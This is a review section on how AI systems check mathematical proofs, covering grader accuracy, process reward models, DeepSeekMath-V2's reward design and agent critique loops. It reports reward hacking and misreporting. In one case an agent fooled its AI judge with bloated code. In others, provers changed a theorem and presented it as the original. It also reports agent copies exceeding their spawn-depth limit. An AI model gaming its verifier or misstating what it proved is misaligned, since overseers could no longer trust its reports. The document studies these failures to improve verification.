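A pass rate close to the experts' can be misleading, because wrongly passed and wrongly failed proofs offset each other in the total. DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was only 4.5 points above the experts', the smallest gap of any model, but out of every 100 proofs it checked, it passed about 13 that were wrong and failed about 8 that were right.

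The inflation was worst in combinatorics, where on average Llama scored proofs 0.36 higher than the experts did and Qwen 2.5 Max scored them 0.30 higher. Both models, unlike GPT-5.2 Pro, also tended to give slightly higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting. When Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter marking scheme that penalized advanced theorems used without derivation, the correlation between its scores and the experts' fell slightly, from 0.69 to 0.67.

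The graders in this study were models from 2025, and newer models are better at mathematics. But the proofs covered textbook material and the graders had a marking scheme, so checking was easier than it is in research.

### Grading flawed olympiad solutions

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested graders on errors meant to be hard to spot. Their test set contains 48 deliberately flawed solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, each with a grade from 0 to 7 that human experts had agreed on. They used quadratic weighted kappa to measure how closely the graders agreed with the experts. This statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a grade four points off counts sixteen times as much as a grade one point off.

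Two human experts who graded the same solutions had an agreement score of 0.76. They gave the same grade to 58% of the solutions and grades within a point of each other to 85%. Every AI grader scored below 0.70, a threshold that some researchers use for automated scoring in education, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without these aids, the best AI grader scored 0.53. These scores measure agreement on grades, so they cannot be used as acceptance rates in the formula, but they show how much AI graders depend on having the answer.

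Some smaller models, such as GPT-5-mini, agreed with the experts more closely when they were not given the reference solution, because they often could not follow it and made things up. Of the four models that Ospanov and colleagues examined most closely, three scored proofs too high by an average of 1.4 to 2.2 points out of 7, even after a majority vote over 16 attempts. The fourth, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored them 0.6 points too low.

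Instead of having the model just choose a grade, Ospanov and colleagues had it write a justification for each of the eight possible grades and then judge how fair each one was, with more attempts for the close contenders. This raised the agreement of Gemini 3 Pro from 0.45 to 0.63. The method needs a reference solution, so it does not work on open problems.

Judging whether a proof is correct is easier than grading it, and even a cheap model can do it fairly well when given a reference proof. In *TCS-BENCH*, Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues (2026) built a verifier for theorems from recent theoretical computer science papers. It asks Gemini 3.1 Flash four times to judge a new proof, with the published proof for reference, and accepts the new proof if at least three verdicts are favorable. On 100 proofs, half of them correct, it agreed with experts more than 90% of the time. If its mistakes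 are evenly divided between correct and incorrect proofs, it is about as accurate as the verifier in the worked example. When only a fifth of the proofs were correct, 69% of the ones that verifier accepted were correct.

### Does skill at solving bring skill at checking?

*Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (Zhang, Fu and Jin, 2026) tested whether GPT-4 and GPT-5 are better at finding mistakes in solutions to problems they can solve themselves. Each model solved 800 problems, half of them grade-school word problems and half harder competition questions. In a separate task, it looked for the first wrong step in someone else's solution to each problem. On the competition questions, GPT-5 assessed 70.5% of the solutions correctly when it had solved the problem itself, and 24.6% when it had not.

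This does not establish that solving skill causes checking skill. Both models recognized 73% to 97% of the solutions without errors, but when there was an error they named the right step only 4.7% to 10% of the time. They would therefore score best on problems whose solutions had no errors, and those are probably the easier problems, which the models also solve more often. The figures for faulty solutions also somewhat understate the models' ability to find errors. In a calculation of tan 315°, GPT-4 described exactly the mistake that the human annotator had found but gave the number of the next step, and this counted as a miss.

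A model may break a rule when writing a proof even if it can apply that rule when checking one. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* tests models on short proofs in formal logic, where a program can check whether each step is valid. Models often wrote proofs with invalid steps, then rejected the same steps when shown them in isolation. A verifier that checks one step at a time may therefore catch errors that the same model made when writing the proof.

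### A model's own proofs

The simplest option is to have the model that wrote the proof check it too, and *QED* started this way. It ran the check in a separate call, because a model that can still see its earlier reasoning tends to accept the argument again. The model still often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs, and *QED* switched to a more independent verifier.

Paparas and colleagues found the same weakness in Gemini 3.1 Pro. When it accepted one of its own proofs, its repeated verdicts were unanimous 93.4% of the time, so asking it again added little information. By contrast, critiques from a different model ranked a correct proof above an incorrect one 85% to 90% of the time.

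They used this to choose between two proofs of the same theorem. Their harness solved 54% of 300 problems when it ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 55% when it ran on Gemini 3.7 Flash. They then had Flash write eight critiques of Pro's proof, and submitted Pro's proof if more than half of the critiques were favorable and Flash's proof otherwise. This raised the success rate to 71%. Perfect choices would have raised it to 72.3%, the share of problems that at least one of the two runs solved. Both models come from Google, so a verifier can be useful even when it comes from the same company as the model it checks.

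Gonzalez and colleagues, however, found almost no favoritism. After adjusting for proof quality and grader strictness, they found that models scored proofs from their own family between 0.014 lower and 0.033 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The two teams' results are compatible because they measured different things. A model can score its own family's proofs fairly on average and still miss the particular mistakes that it tends to make itself.

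Different models can also make mistakes on the same proofs. *LeanPRM* (2026) has a benchmark of proofs whose steps are already reliably labeled right or wrong. Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol each labeled every step correctly in 72% to 80% of the proofs, and all four got the same 26 proofs wrong. A panel of the four would have been wrong about those 26 however the votes were counted.

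### Rejecting proofs that are right

A verifier can also be too strict. Mathematicians leave out conventions that everyone in their field knows, and a verifier that does not apply them may report a gap. Suppose an author writes "let n be a natural number" and then divides by n. Some textbooks start the natural numbers at 1 and others at 0. If the author starts at 1, the division is valid, but a verifier that starts at 0 will report a division by zero.

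Strictness has this drawback even when it works well. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) had an agent take notes on 21 proofs from the February round of First Proof, 11 of them right and 10 wrong. As a cautious mathematician might, the agent splits a proof into steps and writes each one out in more detail. For each step it lists the statements used from the proof itself, the outside theorems used and the routine facts assumed. It has to state every outside theorem exactly and give either a proof or a precise source. This requirement targets one of the most common failures in First Proof, citing theorems that do not exist.

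The agent can call a step flawed only if it can point to a specific false statement or invalid inference, and it must then re-examine the step. It accepts a proof only when every step has passed, and rejects it after five consecutive rounds without progress.

When GPT-5.4 read whole proofs without such notes, it missed the errors in 2.33 of the 10 wrong proofs and rejected 2.67 of the 11 right ones, averaged over three trials. The agent, with the notes, missed none of the wrong proofs but rejected three right ones. A simpler method, in which the model read each proof sentence by sentence without the notes, missed one wrong proof and rejected two right ones. The agent and the simpler method each judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, so the notes changed which mistakes the verifier made but not how many.

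All three rejections came from unstated conventions. The two proofs of problem 10 invert the entries on the diagonal of a matrix. The problem's conditions allow those entries to be zero, but specialists assume they are positive. On problem 7, the agent did not assume that a certain group was linear, meaning that its elements can be written as matrices, although people who work on such groups always do. When Sun supplied the background and reference solution for problem 7, the agent accepted the proof.

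Ten wrong proofs are too few to show that the false acceptance rate is near zero. A verifier that accepted a quarter of all wrong proofs would still reject all ten about 6% of the time. Sun also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when he asked it to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps" instead of asking whether the proof was correct. He suspects that the model had seen discussions of these public problems in training. If so, the result is weak evidence that the new wording helps or that the model would do as well on new proofs.

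One way a verifier can be too strict is by treating a trivial error as a serious one. In a research paper, either kind of error may consist of a couple of wrong symbols. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that models tend to confuse important errors with harmless typos, which matters for tests of verifiers.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier called OSVerify. One part divides the proof into smaller and smaller pieces and proposes as many possible errors as it can. Another part decides whether each proposed error is imaginary, real but minor, or serious enough to invalidate the proof. OSVerify rejects a proof only if at least one error is serious. Judging a specific proposed error was much easier than judging a whole proof. On First Proof solutions, the same model's chance of ranking a real case above a false one was 68% when it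 judged whole proofs and 90% when it judged specific errors.

Simply taking more votes did not achieve this. If one objection among 16 verdicts is enough to reject a proof, the verifier rejects more than 10% of the correct proofs from First Proof. If rejection requires all 16 to object, it accepts about 70% of the incorrect ones.

### What "correct" is worth in research

For a research agent, losing a correct proof can be worse than reading a wrong one, since correct proofs of hard theorems are rare. Nie and colleagues therefore limit the share of correct proofs that the verifier may reject, for example to 5%, and then have it reject as many wrong proofs as it can. They used weak models to imitate a verifier faced with problems beyond its ability. With the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify rejected 58% of the wrong First Proof solutions under this limit, compared with 36% for a vote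 among 16 verdicts.

Suppose that 5% of an agent's proofs are correct. Without a verifier, an expert has to read 20 proofs for each correct one. With the vote, the expert reads about 14, and with OSVerify about 9, which is less than half as many. But a proof that OSVerify accepts still has only about an 11% chance of being correct, so nobody should cite it as a theorem on the verdict alone.

Verifiers that run on the strongest models do better, though there is no comparable measurement of their rates on new research. Nie and colleagues attached OSVerify to a proving agent working on three open statements in the Langlands program, a set of conjectures linking number theory with other fields. OSVerify accepted the final proofs, and experts later confirmed all three.

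Even repeated acceptance by strong models may be weak evidence that a proof is correct. A recent paper proves the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years. An earlier version contained an error. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* records 12 rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, none of which found the error. Human readers missed it too. OSVerify found it while running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than GPT-6 Astra.

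Twelve acceptances by similar models may be only slightly stronger evidence than one, because their reviews, like their attempts at a proof, are not independent. If the rounds were independent and each had a 10% chance of missing the error, the chance of 12 misses would be one in a trillion. The evidence is weaker still when an agent keeps revising a proof until a verifier accepts it, or when a model has been trained on the verifier's verdicts.

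A verifier's objection is more useful than its acceptance because it is easier for a person to check. OSVerify found the mistakes that OpenAI's own models had overlooked in the eleven OpenAI preprints. It identified where each mistake was, so experts could confirm it without refereeing the whole paper. To confirm an answer of "correct", an expert has to read the entire proof.

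## Can a model be trained on its reasoning steps instead of its answers alone?

A model can be trained on judgements of its reasoning, and this has produced better proofs than rewarding correct answers alone. The judgements usually come from an AI verifier, which developers also use to check finished proofs. The verifier can make mistakes, so a model can learn to write incorrect proofs that the verifier accepts.

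### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each problem several times. A program gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Outcome supervision bases the reward on the final answer alone, while process supervision bases it on judgements of the individual steps.

Rewarding correct answers teaches a model to find them, and it is easy to do because a program can compare each answer with a key. But bad reasoning earns the full reward whenever the answer happens to be right. For example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. Most theorems have no final answer to compare, so this reward can't train a model to prove them. It also doesn't locate mistakes. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and goes wrong at step 12. Training on the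 answer alone makes all 20 steps less likely, including the 11 sound ones. On hard problems most attempts fail, so marking another one wrong teaches the model very little.

Process supervision would mark the first 11 steps right and the twelfth wrong. But it requires judging every step, which takes far more work than providing an answer key. It can also miss what a solution leaves out. For example, n² + n is even for every whole number n. A proof might show that if n is even then n² is even, so n² + n is even, and stop there. Every step is valid, but the proof doesn't cover odd n.

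### How a process reward model works

A process reward model scores each step of a solution between 0 and 1, estimating the probability that the step is correct. It learns from solutions with labeled steps. An outcome reward model gives the whole solution a single score and learns from solutions labeled by whether their final answers are right.

To compare two solutions, a program has to combine each solution's step scores into one number. It can multiply them, which estimates the probability that every step is correct, or take the minimum, which rates the solution by its weakest step. The two rules can rank solutions differently, as with these two four-step solutions.

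| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Solution B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The product ranks B higher, because the four small doubts about A together outweigh the one larger doubt about B. The minimum ranks A higher, because B has the weakest single step. The product is the better rule if the scores are accurate probabilities. But if the reward model is cautious and gives 0.9 to clearly correct steps, the product penalizes A unfairly, and it penalizes long solutions most. Twenty steps at 0.95 each have a product of 0.36.

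A solver can write many solutions to a problem, and a program then submits the one with the highest combined score. The step scores can also serve as rewards during training, so that the solver gets feedback after every step instead of once at the end.

### Where the step labels come from

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, paid people to label the steps in 75,000 solutions written by a model based on GPT-4. The labelers marked each step positive, negative or neutral (valid but no real progress) and stopped at the first wrong one, producing about 800,000 labels. Most of the solutions had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model, so each of those contained at least one mistake that the reward model had missed.

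The process reward model then chose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems, and its choice had the right answer 78.2% of the time. Scoring each solution by its lowest step score instead of the product of its step scores made little difference, giving 77.6%. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model chose a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. This comparison is imperfect because the outcome model had learned from a different and much larger set of solutions. But training on step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment where both models learned from the same solutions. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues had found little difference between the two methods on grade-school problems, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to the smaller number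 of step labels in that study.

The reward model trained on step labels could still accept wrong steps. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag of five colors to Bob's identical bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The solver counted five ways to end with matching bags, one per color, and the reward model accepted this step. There are ten ways, because Bob has two balls of the right color to choose from. Lightman and colleagues used their reward models only to choose among solutions, not to train the solver.

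In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a solver on its reasoning steps, using a language model instead of human labelers. To label a step, the model finishes the solution from that point several times. The simpler of two rules counts the step as good if at least one of these continuations reaches the known answer. The other scores the step by the share of continuations that do.

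Math-Shepherd trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, with a reward after every reasoning step. The model's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on competition problems. With a single reward for the whole solution, it rose to 81.8% and 31.3%, about two points lower on each.

These automatic labels record whether the model can still reach the right answer from a step, not whether the step is true. Suppose Ana buys 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 2 pens, and a solution begins "3 × 4 = 14". A continuation may recalculate the product as 12 and finish with the correct answer, 10, so the wrong step gets a good label. If one continuation in ten recovers like this, the chance that at least one does is 34% with four continuations, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. In a check against human judgements of 160 steps, the labels were 86% accurate with four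 continuations and became less accurate with more, which Wang and colleagues attribute to false positives of this kind. The method can also give a bad label to a sound step if the model cannot finish the problem from there. It needs a known answer, so it cannot label the steps of a proof.

Newer work uses programs that check logic to label reasoning steps. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) turns each step into a separate inference and tests it with Z3, an automatic logic solver. *LeanPRM* labels steps using checks in Lean and trains a verifier that reads only ordinary prose. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) has the model list the earlier statements each step uses, its conclusion and the rule of logic it applies, so that a program can check the step directly.

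### From step scores to written critiques

Developers have moved towards verifiers that read the whole proof, write out the problems they find and then give a verdict, because step scores do not show what is wrong with a step or whether a case is missing. The reward is for the whole proof but still depends on the reasoning. The solver can also use the critique to revise its proof, and a second model can check whether the objections are real.

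Learning to judge solutions may also help a model write them. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model only to judge its own answers made it better at solving problems.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the most fully documented system of this kind in late 2025. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, began with the verifier. Experts scored a sample of AI-written olympiad proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier learned to write an analysis of each proof and predict the experts' score, s. If it predicted s′, its reward was

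R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

multiplied by a term that was 1 if the answer had the required format and 0 otherwise. A verifier that gave 1 to a proof the experts had scored 0.5 therefore earned 0.5.

This reward gives a verifier full marks for scoring a flawed proof correctly, even if the verifier invented the flaw it reported. DeepSeek therefore added a meta-verifier, another model trained on expert ratings to judge whether the objections in an analysis are real and justify the score. Its rating, R_meta, became a third factor in the verifier's reward, so an invented objection could reduce the reward to zero. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. However, the meta-verifier measured that quality, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it.

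The next step was to train the generator, the model that writes proofs. It had to produce a proof and then an honest assessment of the proof, in the same form as the verifier's analysis. Its reward was

R = 0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z

again only if the format was right. R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof, and R_Z is the reward for the self-assessment, calculated as R_score × R_meta. The table shows the result for proofs that the verifier scores as fully right or fatally flawed, assuming that a self-assessment with the right score also has a sound analysis.

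| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A generator that writes a flawed proof gets a reward of 0.24 if it admits the flaw and nothing if it claims success. This addresses a weakness DeepSeek had seen before, when generators declared their own proofs correct even though the verifier easily found errors.

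The formula also determines how confident the generator should be before it claims success. If the proof has probability p of passing, claiming success earns p on average, while admitting failure earns 0.76p + 0.24(1 − p). Claiming success therefore earns more whenever p is above one half. The penalty for wrong proofs in the simplified version of First Proof's October scoring sets the same threshold, which is low for anyone who wants to rely on the claim. Changing the 0.24 weight would change how much honesty is rewarded, but not the threshold.

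As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, so the verifier needed harder examples. DeepSeek labeled these automatically. The verifier analyzed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier assessed every objection. A proof got a low score if enough of the harshest analyses held up, and a score of 1 if no objection did. DeepSeek discarded the unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labeling entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with expert judgement. But if every analysis misses a flaw, the proof gets the label "correct", and the next verifier learns to accept that flaw.

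Using a lot of computation at test time, the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. Human experts graded the proofs. On the problems it did not fully solve, the generator usually identified the real gaps in its own proofs.

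### Later systems

DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, so other groups could use it as a judge. In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, SU-01, first on final answers and then on DeepSeekMath-V2's verdicts on whole proofs. SU-01's scores after each stage, in percent, show what each kind of reward adds.

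| Stage of training | Final answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 59.8 | 57.6 | 14.8 |
| After rewards for answers | 77.2 | 76.7 | 25.2 |
| After rewards for proofs | 77.5 | 77.1 | 38.1 |

Rewarding SU-01 for its answers also improved its proofs, so a model that learns to find answers also learns something about arguments. Rewarding it for proofs then helped only with the hardest proofs. That gain may not be due entirely to the proof rewards, because in the same stage Li and colleagues also trained SU-01 to repair its failed proofs and to repeat its rare successes.

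The strongest openly documented successor comes from the chip company Nvidia. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained two specialist versions of the Nemotron 3 Ultra model. They trained one by reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems, using DeepSeek's reward without its self-assessment term. They trained the other to imitate about 415,000 examples written by a newer DeepSeek model, more than half of them critiques of proofs.

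On 30 test problems worth 210 points, the ordinary version of Nemotron scored 162 and the reinforcement-trained version scored 180. The two specialists and the ordinary version entered the 2026 olympiad together, without Lean or any other tool, and scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal threshold. Official graders gave the system full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two.

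### Learning to satisfy the verifier

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns the reward, including wrong answers that the verifier accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) demonstrates this with a toy task in which a model has to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, following a table, but the verifier checks only the last pair. A model that gets just the last pair right earns as much as one that gets all six right. A verifier that reads proofs has less obvious gaps, but *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that long training against any learned reward model pushes the solver towards unusual outputs that score well but miss the real goal. Judging steps instead of answers does not remove this danger. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a process reward model is also learned, so a solver can game it in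 the same way.

The clearest recorded case of an agent learning to fool its judge comes from outside mathematics. During the development of *Gaia2* (2026), a test environment for AI agents, an agent in training learned to put increasingly complex code into its messages. The code overwhelmed the AI judge, which then passed failed attempts. *QED* reports subtler behavior in mathematics, where provers changed a quantifier, added an assumption or proved only a special case, then presented the result as the original theorem. *QED* treats this as a form of the same problem, since the proof may be valid and still not answer the question.

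A solver can also outgrow its verifier without tricking it. Before Mistral-7B was trained on Math-Shepherd's step rewards, the reward model picked a right answer from its solutions to competition problems 37.3% of the time, against 35.1% for a majority vote. After training, both figures rose, but the majority vote was ahead, with 42.3% against 41.1%. On easier grade-school problems, the reward model stayed slightly ahead.

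AI graders can also overrate the proofs of models that learned from AI verdicts. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) had a DeepSeek model grade DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs of hard olympiad problems 64 times each. The average score was 73.8%, about 12 points above the human rating. A different scoring rule gave 57.7%, about 4 points below the human rating. Some of the 12-point excess may be leniency that AI graders show towards other models' proofs too.

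At the 2026 olympiad, Nvidia's own verifiers put the system's score at about 32, two points too high. Moshkov and colleagues later had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 grade the proofs, and these models also gave a score of about 32. Both groups of graders credited the same two failed proofs. The solver had not trained against the three outside models, so it had not simply learned the quirks of its own verifier. Either AI verifiers from different companies miss the same errors, or training taught the solver to write proofs that persuade AI graders in general.

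Developers have tried several countermeasures:

- **Cleaning the input.** Before the judge saw a response, Li and colleagues replaced any that contained stray formatting markers or severe repetition with a fixed fallback answer, so that the model could not earn a reward by confusing the judge. *Gaia2*'s developers stopped the code trick by adding a check on style.
- **Judging the critique.** *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also trains its verifier with a meta-verifier, and its full pipeline accepts a proof only if eight separate checks all pass it. The pipeline judged new proofs considerably better than GPT-5.5 did.
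- **Demanding unanimity.** Nvidia's search accepted a proof only if all 16 verdicts from its two specialists were favorable. Measured against the outside jury on 300 proofs, this rule accepted only 1.1% of the wrong proofs, but it rejected 81.3% of the right ones. Requiring 14 favorable verdicts instead of 16 raised the share of wrong proofs accepted to 17%.

Requiring verifiers to agree unanimously does not catch errors that they all miss. One of the 25 proofs that passed Nvidia's rule was badly wrong because it assumed that rearranging the columns of a grid changes nothing. The ordinary version of the model also gave this proof a perfect score all eight times. Li and colleagues found the same kind of invalid step in SU-01's failed answer to a problem from the 2025 olympiad. Both teams had fine-tuned on proofs written by DeepSeek models, which may explain the shared error, though neither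 team tested this.

A reward from a proof assistant does not depend on a learned judge. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean's feedback to set a reward for each tactic, a command that carries out one step of a Lean proof. An invalid step gets no reward, however persuasive it looks. But the solver must write its proofs in Lean, so training with this reward does not directly teach it to write sound proofs in prose.

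## How do agents check their own work while they search?

Most proof-writing agents use a model to criticize each draft, fix the problems it flags, and stop when it accepts the proof. This critic works like a verifier in training, except that its verdict changes the next draft rather than the model's parameters. The loop removes many errors, but it also gives a wrong proof many chances to be accepted. How much the result can be trusted depends on the final check and on whether the agent is allowed to decline to answer.

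### The loop, step by step

ProofCouncil solved the most problems in both First Proof benchmarks, and its developers have published its code and prompts. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that ran in June. An author agent, GPT-5.5 Pro with web search and code execution, proposes a proof. It keeps the proof, the references and a file of research notes, so that later rounds have a record of which ideas failed.

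A critic, which is another instance of the same model, then reads the proof paragraph by paragraph and looks up the cited results. The author revises the proof in response to the critic's report. Once per round, the author can also ask a question of a council of three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 Pro), which answer separately. The council is prompted for new approaches rather than verdicts. The author can send calculations or literature searches to a compute worker, an agent with mathematical software.

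Agents are weak at repairing their proofs. In *From Atomic to Agentic*, Kuang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that models from late 2025 could often explain why a step needed changing but not propose a workable next step. ProofCouncil often got stuck patching the same spot in a proof round after round. Running several attempts in parallel might help, but it would cost much more.

Another harness, *RMA* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), has a stricter repair routine. It ranks the open gaps by how badly each one damages the proof, then by how many later claims depend on it. The solver fixes only the first few, with small patches that leave the rest of the text unchanged. In the next round the critic rereads the whole proof, because a patch can break something elsewhere. RMA solved 42.5% of a set of hard research-level problems, compared with 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, the model it uses. Some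 of that gain may come from the extra computation.

ProofCouncil's critic remembers its earlier reviews, so it can check whether the author dealt with them. But a critic with that history may also come to share the author's view, so the harness replaces it every three rounds. When the critic accepts a draft, a fresh critic reads it without the author's comments. The run ends early only if the fresh critic accepts too and the author has marked the proof as ready. Otherwise it continues until it runs out of time, money or rounds.

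The second reading mattered on problem 10 in June, when the critic with a memory accepted seven different drafts and the fresh critic rejected all seven. The referees later agreed that the proof was incomplete. On problem 8, however, a critic accepted a proof that the referees rejected. On problem 3 the critic rejected every draft although the referees passed the result, and ProofCouncil got credit only because it submitted its work without the critic's approval.

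Critics in this loop are unlikely to notice that the author has misread the question, because they start from the author's reading. Schmitt and colleagues ran ProofCouncil on 30 open problems from working mathematicians, who reviewed 21 of the answers. They judged five to be complete solutions and reported no false proofs among the answers that claimed to solve the stated problem, but two answers solved an easier version. To catch this kind of error, RMA runs a separate check on whether the proof interprets the problem in a way that makes it trivial.

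### Twenty tries against one verifier

Suppose an agent cannot solve a problem, so every proof it drafts is wrong. Suppose also that its verifier accepts 5% of wrong proofs. If the agent writes 20 independent drafts, the chance that the verifier rejects all of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The agent therefore has about a 64% chance of ending with a wrong proof that its verifier has accepted.

If a verifier accepts wrong proofs at a rate f, the chance that it accepts at least one of k independent wrong proofs is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. With 20 tries, a rate of 1% gives an 18% chance and a rate of 10% gives 88%. If an agent can solve 10 problems out of 100 and tries 20 times on each of the others, a verifier with a 5% rate will accept a wrong proof for about 58 of the other 90. If it also accepts the 10 right proofs, only about 15% of the problems with an accepted proof have been solved correctly.

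In practice, successive drafts are not independent, which can raise or lower the risk that the critic accepts a flawed one. Drafts often share a flaw, and a critic that caught it once will probably catch it again, which lowers the risk. But the author revises in response to the critic's objections, and may reword a passage in a way that hides the error from the critic without fixing it.

A second judge lowers the risk of accepting a wrong proof, especially if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two judges each accept 5% of wrong proofs independently, a wrong draft passes both with probability 0.25%, and the risk of accepting at least one of 20 wrong drafts falls from 64% to 5%. If the second judge accepts half of the wrong proofs that the first accepted, which is plausible for two copies of one model, the risk falls only to 40%.

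Jiang and colleagues measured how much a separate judge adds to their harness, Ansatz. When the agents that proposed intermediate claims also reviewed them, they rejected 3 of 831. A fresh verifier then re-examined 206 of the accepted claims and rejected 20. One of the seven problems that the self-reviewing version had marked as solved no longer counted as solved.

A checker can also work from the statement alone and write its own proof, because a model that reads an existing proof tends to follow it past a wrong step. Agreement between the two proofs is good but not conclusive evidence that they are correct. In June, two systems made essentially the same mistake on problem 3 without seeing each other's work.

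A final check outside the search gives the most protection. Suppose an independent judge with the same 5% rate of accepting wrong proofs reads only the draft that the loop has accepted, and its verdict is final. The chance of a wrong proof getting through is then 64% × 5%, or about 3%. In the batch of 100 problems, about three wrong proofs would remain beside the 10 right ones, so 78% of the accepted proofs would be right. This works only if the judge's objections do not go back to the author, because otherwise the judge also faces repeated tries. ProofCouncil's fresh critic faced repeated tries on problem 10. With a 5% rate, it would have had a 30% chance of accepting at least one of seven wrong drafts.

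A checker that took no part in the search may still underrate a gap in a proof. When Schmitt and colleagues showed GPT-5.5 Pro the wrong proof of problem 8, it partly identified the weak point but asked only for minor revisions. It asked for major revisions after reading the human solution, and agreed that the central claim had no proof only after reading the referees' reports. No checker has that information when the problem is open.

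### When an outage counts as a rejection

A checking system can also fail when no model misjudges the mathematics. In *VIVA LA VIDA*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) recorded every model call of an agent working on an open problem about communication. Two people exchange bits while an adversary erases some of them, and the question is what fraction of the bits the adversary can erase before the message is lost. The answer lies between 3/5 and 2/3. The agent's three runs, each on a different company's model, took 186 hours and cost $5,694 in total.

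Twelve drafts claimed a complete solution and went to three verifiers, which ran on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent could succeed only if all three approved. If a verifier returned an error, the program stored "not approved", as it did for a proof with a fatal flaw. The Claude verifier produced no usable verdict in ten of the twelve cases, eight times because the program could not read its reply and twice because the connection to the model failed.

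In those ten cases the agent could not have succeeded even with a perfect proof. Nothing in the output showed this, and the log looked the same as if three referees had read the proof and rejected it. Each rule makes sense alone, because an outage should not let an unchecked proof through and unanimity is a cautious standard. Together they made the verifier reject almost every time. Xu and colleagues suggest recording "no verdict" separately from "rejected" and alerting the operator when there is no verdict.

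The agent could start copies of itself to work on parts of the problem, to a maximum depth of five. This safeguard also failed silently with some models. The limit worked with GPT-5.4, but the copies reached depth 8 with Claude and depth 108 with Gemini.

The Gemini verifier approved three of the twelve drafts, each of which claimed that the answer was 2/3, and the GPT verifier rejected all three. An agent with only the Gemini verifier would have announced a solution to an open problem three times. No expert has read the three drafts. Xu and colleagues point out that a second check by the same model might also have blocked them.

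### What a shared library keeps

Many agents store the intermediate results of long searches in a library that later attempts can consult, so errors accumulate along with the results. If a tenth of the stored claims are wrong, which is about the share that the fresh verifier rejected in Ansatz, a proof that uses ten of them has only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that all ten are right.

The library in Xu and colleagues' agent could store false statements as results. A program extracted lemmas from proof attempts and from the verifiers' reviews, keeping only statements that the text both stated and proved. This rule is sound for proofs, but reviewers often reason from an assumption in order to refute it. In a review of the false proof that 2 = 1, for example, a reviewer might write that 2 would equal 1 if cancelling a − b were allowed. A program that drops the condition would store "2 = 1" as a result.

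None of the 93 lemmas in the library had passed verification, and 24 came from reviews of rejected arguments. One of these 24 derives p = 3/7 from the equation p = 1/2 − p/6. The algebra is right, but the lemma doesn't record where the equation came from or whether the reviewer believed it. Provers consulted the library 1,469 times, and 174 of the answers cited at least one of these 24 lemmas. Most of those answers went to the run on GPT-5.4, which had received no reviews of its own and so reused other runs' refutations as facts. Xu and colleagues did not measure whether this made any proof worse.

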